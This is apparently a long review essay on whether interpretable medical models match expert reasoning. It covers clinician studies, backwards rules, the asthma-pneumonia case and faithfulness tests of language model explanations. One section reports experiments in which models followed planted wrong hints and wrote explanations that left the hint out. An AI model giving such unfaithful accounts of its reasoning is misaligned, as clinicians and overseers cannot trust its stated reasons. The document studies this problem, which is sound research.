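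These results concern plausibility and provide little evidence about logic. The researchers chose topics that workers would understand without being able to judge whether a rule was correct. A mycologist might prefer the short rule because odor is informative, or might reject both rules. The experiments do undermine the common assumption that people always find the shortest rule the most convincing. They also show that people without expertise can prefer longer rules, so the Ljubljana physicians' preference may not have been a purely medical judgment.

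Knowledge of the subject may still matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues summarize a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students rated larger models as more comprehensible on labor agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models as more comprehensible on contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. If that pattern holds for specialists, they would be the least satisfied with a one-test tree. But Allahyari and Lavesson inferred the students' knowledge from the subject, and the two subjects could differ in other ways that affected the ratings.

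### Recent studies with clinicians

Most recent studies ask clinicians to judge explanations of a complicated model. These explanations often come from SHAP, a method that gives each input a positive or negative score for its effect on one prediction. The scores add up to the prediction, so a SHAP bar chart looks much like the Ljubljana table of evidence.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The models predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Ten clinicians, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, each assessed 10 real cases. For every case they saw an explanation from a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another, and two explanations of a more opaque model: a SHAP chart and a small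 decision tree that the program AraucanaXAI built around the case. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide, then chose the most suitable one.

SHAP ranked first overall and the Bayesian network last. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases. The emergency physicians were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% of cases and the tree in 36%. One emergency physician, who talked through the survey aloud, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine. So what looks like expert reasoning may depend on the expert's specialty, and the tree's sequence of questions may suit some physicians better than SHAP's sum of evidence.

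The low marks for the Bayesian network don't contradict the Ljubljana findings, since a network differs from a list of weights, and Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training session explained the network badly. Their study compared formats and did not vary the number of tests, so SHAP's success doesn't show that clinicians want more tests. Bergomi and colleagues attribute that success to simplicity, and the two clinicians who talked aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, compared with more than 30 on a tree.

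It also gives a reason to be careful about relying on clinicians' approval. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They interviewed 15 heart specialists in Germany, most of them cardiologists, about a model that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that heart failure will suddenly worsen. All 15 saw the same patient case with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table showing how changes in the values would alter the risk, and a rule that gave thresholds for only two of the values.

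Ten of the 15 said that the rule was too simple or told them nothing new. Ten ranked it last, and twelve ranked SHAP first. One cardiologist objected that "the patient is reduced to two lab values", and another said that experienced cardiologists prefer to see a broader set of data. The Ljubljana physicians reportedly said something very similar about pruned trees, but here we know how many people objected.

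But the rule had other disadvantages besides the number of values. It was a line of text compared with a colored chart, whose design several participants praised. The rule also gave the risk only as between 67% and 100%, which four clinicians thought too vague to act on. A more controlled study would show specialists several trees with the same layout and accuracy that differ only in how many tests they use.

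But two participants ranked the rule first, and 11 commented positively on its usefulness. Some thought it would work well in a discharge letter or for a doctor outside the specialty. This fits the idea that people find a short rule less satisfying when they know the field, because a cardiologist already knows the information in the rule and a general practitioner may not.

In a much smaller study, *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four intensive care physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One of its explanations was an if-then rule that approximated how the system had reached its recommendation. Three of the physicians agreed that the rule was easy to understand and the fourth gave no answer, but all four said it was unsuitable for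 clinical work.

But the four physicians had different reasons from the cardiologists. They feared that the rule would make the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff might learn medical relationships from it that nobody had validated. The first fear is about faithfulness, because the rule stood in for a more complicated model, so it would not apply to a one-test tree, which is as simple as it looks. The second fear is still relevant, since a junior doctor who used the sepsis tree every day could come to believe that a lactate result is enough to make the diagnosis. All four physicians belonged to a research group that helped develop the system, so they may have been unusually alert to what the rule left out.

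### Evidence that experts like short models

Most clinicians in the largest of the recent studies preferred shorter explanations, which seems at first to point the other way. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts which hospital patients will soon die or need intensive care. Of the 38 who answered a question about rules, 32 wanted only the few most important conditions instead of the full list. For explanations that score each input, as SHAP does, 30 of 39 wanted only the top few inputs.

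But the model used 55 kinds of information about each patient, recorded at many times. A clinician who wants to read about five of them may still want the model to consider the other 50. The rules in the survey had between two and six conditions, so even a shortened rule would often have contained more than one test. Although the clinicians preferred short rules to long ones, rules of any length increased their trust in the model less than scores did, by an average of 0.30 compared with 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2.

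Nurses may want less detail than physicians. Jung and colleagues also showed their mock-up to four intensive care nurses, who chose the most concise display of the system's inputs, while the physicians chose the most detailed one. One nurse wrote, "Keep it simple". The researchers didn't show the nurses the if-then rule because the physicians had objected to it so strongly.

Some specialists do prefer decision trees. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, liked a decision tree better than a chart of probabilities or an example of how a different input would change the advice. One said the tree left room for "my own decision making as well". But they also asked for more complex branching than a series of yes-or-no questions, so they weren't asking for the smallest tree.

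Short models are also easier to use correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and others in which people using larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. The study didn't report whether the participants knew anything about the subject. It also measured whether they could apply a model, which concerns interpretability, not logic.

An expert's best reason to want few tests is that tests cost money, take time and sometimes harm patients, which has little to do with explanations. Kononenko's review lists diagnosing with fewer tests among the abilities a medical program should have. Of the methods it compares, only the tree-builders could choose which tests to leave out. Naive Bayes used every test, though physicians praised it. In the hospital example, the one-test tree would spare every patient tests B and C but would make 56 more wrong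 diagnoses among 2,000 people.

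## In what other ways can a readable model fail to reason as an expert does?

A model can use plenty of evidence but in ways no expert would. The Ljubljana table for a hip fracture probably did this when it counted a long wait for surgery as a good sign. A readable model can also fail to separate the effect of a disease from the effect of its treatment, require tests in an impractical order, or include steps that nobody can give a reason for.

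### Evidence that counts in the wrong direction

To screen for dementia, doctors often use short tests in which a patient gives the date, says the months backward and recalls a name and address. They add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, looked for something more accurate. They gave a rule-learning program called FOCL the patients' scores on each question, along with details such as age and years of education. From 300 patient records, it learned these rules:

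1. A patient with more than 5 years of education who doesn't know the date and can't name a nearby street is normal.
2. Otherwise, a patient over 86 who needed to hear the address more than twice before repeating it correctly is normal.
3. Otherwise, a patient with more than 9 years of education who made fewer than 2 mistakes in recalling the address is normal.
4. Everyone else is impaired.

Anybody can apply this list, but four of its seven conditions are backwards. Forgetting the date, for example, counts toward a verdict of "normal".

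Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a program learns such conditions. First, FOCL adds conditions to a rule one at a time, and each one leaves fewer patients to learn from. In a small group, a few lucky guesses at the day of the week, or one wrong diagnosis in the records, can make a useless question look informative. Second, several conditions may be about equally informative, and the program picks whichever is slightly more informative, whether or not it makes medical sense. In earlier work, Murphy and Pazzani searched for every decision tree that fitted a set of 20 cases and found more than 25,000. On average, about 20 of them had five tests or fewer.

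Pruning cut the average length of FOCL's lists from 18.6 conditions to 4.7, and the average number of backwards conditions from 12.1 to 2.1. However, pruning can also remove useful tests.

The researchers then told FOCL in which direction each answer could count, so that it would skip any condition that broke one of these monotonicity constraints. Over 50 random training and test splits, average accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The researchers also reversed every constraint, so that old age, for instance, could only count against dementia. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%, still above the 86.7% for C4.5's trees without constraints. A clinic that checked only accuracy could easily have missed the reversal.

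Neurologists did not miss it. Pazzani and colleagues generated 16 lists with constraints and 16 without, each from a random sample of 200 patients, and printed them on separate sheets in random order. Two neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow each list, from 0 to 10:

| | Average rating without constraints | Average rating with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who worked on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
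| Neurologist with no connection to it | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist knew what the researchers hoped to achieve, but the second did not. Both neurologists' willingness correlated more strongly with the number of backward conditions (0.43 and 0.62, ignoring sign) than with the total number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). All the lists were short, however, so length had little chance to matter.

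Even with the constraints, the independent neurologist's average rating was only 2.38 out of 10. One of the constrained lists suggests why. Its last rule before the default classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, so a retired professor who failed every question would pass the screening. The rule breaks no constraint because the researchers had specified that education makes impairment less likely.

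The same three researchers extended the work in 2001. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* covers dementia screening and the risk of mental retardation (the study's term). The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

Linear regression, which makes a prediction by adding up weighted inputs, can have the same problem as rules. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, Pazzani explains that a factor that should count in favor of a decision may get a negative weight. Pazzani's experiments confirmed that users notice the signs of the weights.

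### A correlation mistaken for a cause

The backward conditions in the dementia rules probably came from chance patterns in the data, since accuracy was just as good without them. A condition can also be backward because the records contain a real pattern that has little to do with the disease.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, an American project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but no person could read them. A less accurate program produced readable rules, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

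According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern behind this rule was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

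A hypothetical example shows why the rule is dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, but 5% die in intensive care, and 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain only the 5% and the 10%, so a program that fits them well will produce a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Its predictions will be accurate as long as doctors keep sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. If a hospital uses the predictions to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients who most need to be admitted.

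More records of the same kind would only make the pattern clearer. Testing the model on new patients would not reveal the error either. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that aggressive treatment had lowered the death rate in the test data as well as the training data. Researchers could get better data by randomly withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients, but that would be unethical.

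People caught the error because they could read the rule. Caruana and colleagues are sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since the networks were trained on the same kind of records, but nobody could see it in them. The team knew ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients. They worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then advise against admitting them.

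The project therefore chose logistic regression, a readable method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It was much less accurate on one of the project's two datasets, with an area under the curve of 0.77 instead of 0.86. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

This case is the main argument for treating interpretability and logic as separate criteria. The readable rules were wrong about asthma, and people found the error because they could read the rules. The neural networks were presumably just as wrong. A single score for both qualities would have penalized the readable model for the asthma rule but not the networks for the same mistake, because nobody could see it there. Someone who assumed that a readable model must also be sensible would never have questioned the rule.

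Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the original datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. For each input, a graph shows how much every possible value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk, and similar charts cover a few pairs of inputs. The model was slightly more accurate than both logistic regression and a random forest. Its graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk of death, and they showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognized as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

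Other graphs reflected how the hospitals kept their records. Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The risk also appeared constant between heart rates of 40 and 120, but the data contained no heart rates in that range, because whoever recorded them had entered normal ones as zero. A reader who trusted the graph would have been misled about heart rate. People can find such errors in a readable model, but someone has to examine every graph and know enough to be suspicious.

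### Tests in the wrong order

A tree can interpret every test correctly and still put the tests in an impractical order. *Permutation Decision Trees* gives the order in which experts test for cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. They start with blood tests of liver function. If the results are abnormal, they do an ultrasound scan, and if that is abnormal too, they use Fibroscan, a device that measures the stiffness of the liver. They examine a tissue sample only after these tests. The paper describes a hypothetical program that puts Fibroscan first and the tissue sample second. A doctor could easily read this tree, but every patient would have to start with an expensive test that many local hospitals don't have.

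Programs can produce such trees because information gain does not account for a test's cost, whether it could harm the patient, or whether an easier test could make it unnecessary.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cirrhosis. A blood test is abnormal in all 100 of them and in 200 of the 900 others. A biopsy, in which a doctor takes a piece of the liver with a needle, always gives the right answer. Before any test, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The biopsy removes all of it, while the blood test gains only 0.194 bits, so the program puts the biopsy first and then has no use for the blood test. A physician would start with the blood test and do a biopsy only if it was abnormal:

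| | Biopsy first | Blood test first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves in the tree | 2 | 3 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 1,000 | 300 |

The two trees are equally accurate, but the physician's spares 700 people a procedure that can cause bleeding. A penalty on leaves would favor the tree that starts with a biopsy, because it is smaller.

How much the order matters depends on what the tree is for. If every patient already has all the results, the order of the questions doesn't affect anyone's care, and a doctor might object only that the tree presents the results oddly. If staff use the tree to decide which test to order next, its first question determines which test every patient gets first. Hospitals that follow the usual sequence also have few biopsy results for people with normal blood tests, so a program trained on their records may recommend a biopsy as the first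 test with little data on how it would perform in that role.

### Steps without a reason

A specialist may also be able to read every line of a model without seeing why it works. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined short programs from FunSearch, a system published in 2023. FunSearch has a language model write many variants of a program, keeps those that score best on a test, and has the model write new variants of them. Its creators wrote that these programs tend to be interpretable.

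In the bin packing problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin with enough room. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A program scores each available bin and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The standard method, BestFit, puts the item in the bin that will have the least free space left afterward.

Herrmann and Pallez found one FunSearch program, c12, fairly easy to explain. It is a list of if-then statements designed for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. In effect, it puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would remain free. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less space than that can't take another. If many more items are coming, it is better to keep a bin open than to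 close it with a lot of space wasted. With 500 items, c12 used an average of 2% fewer bins than BestFit, but with fewer than 90 items it did worse.

The other program, c14, was designed for bins of 100 units and a different distribution of sizes. It first calculates

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right)\left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the size of the item, $b$ is the free space in the bin and $c$ is the bin's capacity. It makes this score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

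Anyone with a calculator can work through these steps. For an item of 50 units and a bin with 60 units free, $f$ is about 33.5. But Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in such problems, could not tell from the code why the program worked, and found the subtraction especially hard to explain. To learn what c14 did, they compared its choices with those of a simpler method, item by item. They found that it usually opens a new bin when the item would leave less than about 20 units free in an old one, unless the fit is exact. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. They write that they could have studied a black box the same way.

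Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c14 is readable but not interpretable, because they expect an interpretable program to help people understand why it behaves as it does and learn something from it. If interpretability only requires that people can follow the steps, c14 is fairly interpretable, since a person can reproduce any single decision. It does worse on logic, because no specialist would choose a bin based on the score of whichever bin came before it in a list.

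Herrmann and Pallez showed that a rule could perform well without this obscurity. Their rule has two thresholds, $a$ and $b$. It puts an item into the tightest bin if at most $a$ units would remain free, otherwise into a bin with at least $b$ units to spare, and into a new bin if neither is possible. With suitable thresholds, it used slightly fewer bins than each FunSearch program on the task that program was designed for. The researchers admit that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them.

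A user who knows the reason also knows when to expect trouble. The two-threshold rule should help when there are many items and few small ones, and its thresholds need adjusting if the sizes change. A user can't learn from c14's formula when it will perform badly. On one other distribution of sizes, c14 performed so badly that its results did not fit on the researchers' graph.

### What a reader can look for

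Each of these failures leaves a sign that a reader can find in the model, and each would draw a different objection from an expert:

| Failure | Visible sign | Expert's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence counts in the wrong direction | Not knowing the date counts toward "normal" | Confusion about the date is a symptom of dementia. |
| The model mistakes a correlation for a cause | Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death | These patients survived because they got intensive care. |
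| Tests come in the wrong order | The first question needs a biopsy | A blood test would have spared most patients the needle. |
| The steps have no rationale | A bin's score depends on the bin before it in the list | The neighboring bin has no bearing on whether this one is a good choice. |

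## Can an explanation match expert reasoning when the model itself is hard to follow?

An explanation can match expert reasoning even when nobody can follow the whole model. Sometimes the explanation is accurate because the model does use evidence much as an expert would, though it has too many parts to trace. In other cases, a language model gives reasons that an expert would accept, but something else may have produced its answer. A reader who sees only the explanation usually can't tell these cases apart.

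### A network of medical knowledge

The arrows in a Bayesian network show which variables depend on which, as a symptom depends on a disease. ALARM, a research prototype from 1989, is a mid-sized network with 37 variables from heart and lung physiology. It uses the readings anesthesiologists monitor during surgery to calculate the probabilities of several emergencies. A specialist can judge whether each arrow makes medical sense.

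ALARM's reasoning is much harder to follow. If nine readings are known, 28 variables remain unknown, and the answer depends in principle on every combination of their values. Even if each variable had only two possible values, that would be about 268 million combinations. Computers have shortcuts for this calculation, but no person could do it at the operating table.

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper list four reasons why such a network's conclusion might surprise a user. There may be too many findings to combine, the findings may conflict, the user may not understand how a finding affects the conclusion, or the user may disagree with the developers about what the findings imply. The last reason concerns logic, and the other three concern interpretability.

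Suermondt and Cooper's program INSITE explains a conclusion by analyzing the network's calculations. It shows which findings support the conclusion, which conflict with it, and which arrows carry each finding's effect. Six anesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed 10 written cases, half with ALARM alone and half with INSITE's explanations as well. Participants added new wrong diagnoses in seven of the 65 assessments without explanations and in one of the 65 with them. However, the researchers had chosen cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, so the trial doesn't show whether explanations help a doctor reject a wrong conclusion.

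### A network that imitates radiologists

When radiologists assess a mass in the breast, they look closely at its edge, or margin. A clearly defined ("circumscribed") margin is reassuring, while a "spiculated" one, with spikes radiating outward, suggests cancer. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, designed a neural network that also judges the margin first, by comparing it with earlier cases:

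1. The network converts the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. It compares every cell with 11 prototypes, which are patches of training images that show typical circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated margins. The similarity score is $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the squared distance between the two sets of 512 numbers and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Near-identical patches get a high score and very different ones a score near zero.
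3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest scores.
4. It combines these averages into a score for each type of margin.
5. It estimates the probability of cancer from the three margin scores alone.

A radiologist can see which part of the mass the network matched to which earlier case. The researchers first tried an existing design, which was accurate but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the images. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the researchers penalized the network during training for finding matches elsewhere.

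The final network correctly classified 83% of the margins in 78 test images. Barnett and colleagues found it no less accurate than an ordinary neural network trained on the same images. But they had excluded masses with obscured margins, which made up 51% of their collection, because such masses usually need further imaging.

People can follow only part of this network. The last three steps involve few numbers, and anyone can look at the matched patches. But nobody can interpret the 512 numbers, so nobody can be sure why the network treats two patches as similar. It might be responding to brightness instead of spikes.

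Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this "moderate" interpretability by design, because it combines a deep neural network with more readable parts. Decision trees and regression models have the "strong" form. Grote thinks comparing a case with earlier ones is closer to clinical reasoning than using heat maps, which "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". But Grote notes that nobody had shown that the design reduces clinicians' errors, and that it may not work for diseases whose signs are poorly understood. In predicting cancer, the network's area under the curve was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91.

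Grote also asks whether it matters that the explanation is built into the network instead of added afterward. It matters for the later steps, because the network calculates the margin scores only from the similarity scores. The matches it displays must therefore have determined its verdict. A heat map added to a finished network may not show what determined the verdict.

### Reasons written by a language model

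A language model trained on a lot of medical writing can list suitable findings for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one. Such an explanation can seem logical, and a measure of expert alignment like T-FIX could give it a high score. But if the model actually chose its answer because of a pattern in the question's wording, the explanation is unfaithful, because it presents expert reasoning that the model didn't use.

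In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) deliberately separated the explanation from the decision. One program diagnosed photographs of skin. The researchers then gave each photograph and its diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V cited signs that dermatologists use, but it had played no part in the diagnosis and had no information about how the other program worked.

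When one language model produces both the answer and the explanation, a gap between them is harder to detect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Checking the explanation against a list can't show whether it caused the answer. To find out, researchers have to change part of the model's input and see whether the answer changes.

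### How often the stated reasons drive the answer

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gave its answer and up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question for each step. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

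The other 90% of the steps may still have been relevant. Suppose a patient in the hospital example is positive on tests A, B and C, and a tree that takes a majority vote predicts "ill". A faithful explanation would cite all three results, but it would score zero because removing any one of them leaves two positives and the same prediction. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps misses such combinations and gives only a lower bound.

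Their other experiment avoids this problem. They added a hint to each question, such as a statement that option B was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A model can be expected to follow an explicit hint, but an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms leaves out what changed the answer. Placing the correct answer at option B in all the example questions, however, had little effect on the models.

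In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six other models on 150 exam questions. Most of the models were small enough for anyone to download and run. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterward.

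That difference could have less worrying explanations. An easy question may contain more evidence than a model needs, so removing one piece doesn't change the answer. An unsure model may also change its answer regardless of what the researchers remove. One of the six models gave its most common answer only 73% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. In general, the more consistently a model answered a question, the less often removing a concept changed its answer, so the test probably measures uncertainty as well as faithfulness.

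Afolabi and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bedi and others, who replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis from the patient's findings should have been able to reject the remaining options, but every model's accuracy fell substantially.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It scored ten models' diagnoses and compared their stated reasoning with that of an expert panel. The diagnosis and reasoning scores never differed by three points or more in 3,033 combinations of case and model. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but a model that chose a diagnosis by pattern matching and then wrote suitable reasons for it would also get similar scores. The result is good evidence that the stated reasoning is logical, but it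 does not test whether that reasoning is faithful to how the model chose the diagnosis.

### How these explanations affect radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

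Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors.

The figures on wrong advice support this conclusion only when the step-by-step argument is compared with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80.0% of the time and the step-by-step argument 30.4% of the time, but they followed the plain diagnosis only 30.6% of the time. These percentages come from very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it argued step by step.

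GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it argued step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

Errors in the reasoning seem to have mattered little to the radiologists. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step argument was flawed and 90.8% of the time when it was sound.

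Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful to a radiologist. If it mentions masses in the liver, the radiologist can look for them on the scan. This helps check the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how the model will handle the next patient.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared GPT-4V's explanations with other formats. In one part, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, of which the AI had classified 10 correctly and two incorrectly. The AI's advice changed their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

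| What accompanied the AI's prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V's written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still gave the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. Compared with a confidence level alone, written reasons improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written reasons would give worse results than a confidence level alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

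Written reasons also affected people's confidence. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had help from a language model.

GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. For one harmless but unusual mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Dermatologists do look for asymmetry, but a lay person can't easily judge how much of it should cause concern.

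People may judge a model's answers better when they can check its reasons themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, because they contain all the information needed to answer them. Participants recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this effect.

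In the other part of the dermatology experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the format. Their overall accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 points with only a prediction and a confidence level, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons. In Zewe's report, Xu suggests that clinicians compare the AI's reasons with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the reasons to form an opinion.

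However, the physicians' first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Physicians were less resistant in another study, cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), in which language models' explanations made them more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

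The timing of the AI's advice also mattered. Xu and colleagues measured the share of physicians who were right only on cases that the AI also got right. When the advice came with written reasons, this share was 19 percentage points higher if physicians saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, a larger increase than with any other format. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

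## How can each criterion be measured?

Researchers measure interpretability by giving people a model and testing what they can do with it. They measure logic by comparing the model, or its explanation, with a written account of how experts reason. The two kinds of test need different materials and often different people.

### Testing whether people can follow a model

The most direct test of interpretability is simulation, in which a person gets a model and a new case and must work out the model's output. In 2018, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 online workers for such experiments. The models were decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules, about imaginary aliens. Some participants got rules that matched aliens' symptoms with drugs, and others got rules that matched situations, such as weekends, with foods. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had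 to rely on the rules.

Each participant answered three kinds of question:

- **Simulation:** What would the model recommend for this alien?
- **Verification:** Does this suggested drug or food agree with the model?
- **What-if:** If one of the alien's symptoms were different, would that change whether the suggestion is right?

The researchers recorded people's accuracy, how long they took to answer correctly, and how difficult they rated each question from 1 to 5. Between questions, the researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the length of the rules, and how often the alien's symptoms appeared in them. They also varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that can recur in several rules.

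Intermediate concepts slowed people down the most, by about six seconds each. An extra rule added only about one second, and repeated symptoms made little difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept was named and defined separately than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest testing whether the result holds for familiar concepts. A physician, for example, knows what "SIRS-positive" means, but a lay reader would have to look it up. A rule that uses the term may therefore do better on logic but worse on interpretability for that reader.

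More complex rules had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed. If the researchers had recorded only accuracy, they might have concluded that complexity doesn't matter. What-if questions were harder than simulation. In the experiments on the number and length of rules, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer, and people got them wrong more often. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, so a rating might serve as a simpler substitute for a timed test. However, online workers earn more per hour when they answer quickly, which may have made slow questions seem more difficult.

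Only 367 of the 900 participants remained in the analysis, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who can already handle rules of this kind.

Participants could follow the alien rules even though there was no expert reasoning for the rules to match. Separating the two criteria takes more care with a real model and a real expert. Suppose the one-test tree for sepsis agrees with physicians on 90% of patients. A physician asked to predict the tree's output could ignore the tree, make their own diagnosis, and be right 90% of the time. A researcher might then conclude that the physician had followed the tree. On the other 10% of patients, the physician would be wrong every time. A simulation test for experts should therefore include many cases on which they would disagree with the model, such as a marathon runner with high lactate and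 no infection, and report those results separately.

Simulation can also test explanations of a model that nobody can read. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants saw an AI system's decisions on a series of cases, each with an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the system's decisions on new cases without explanations. Unlike their helpfulness ratings, these predictions show what participants learned.

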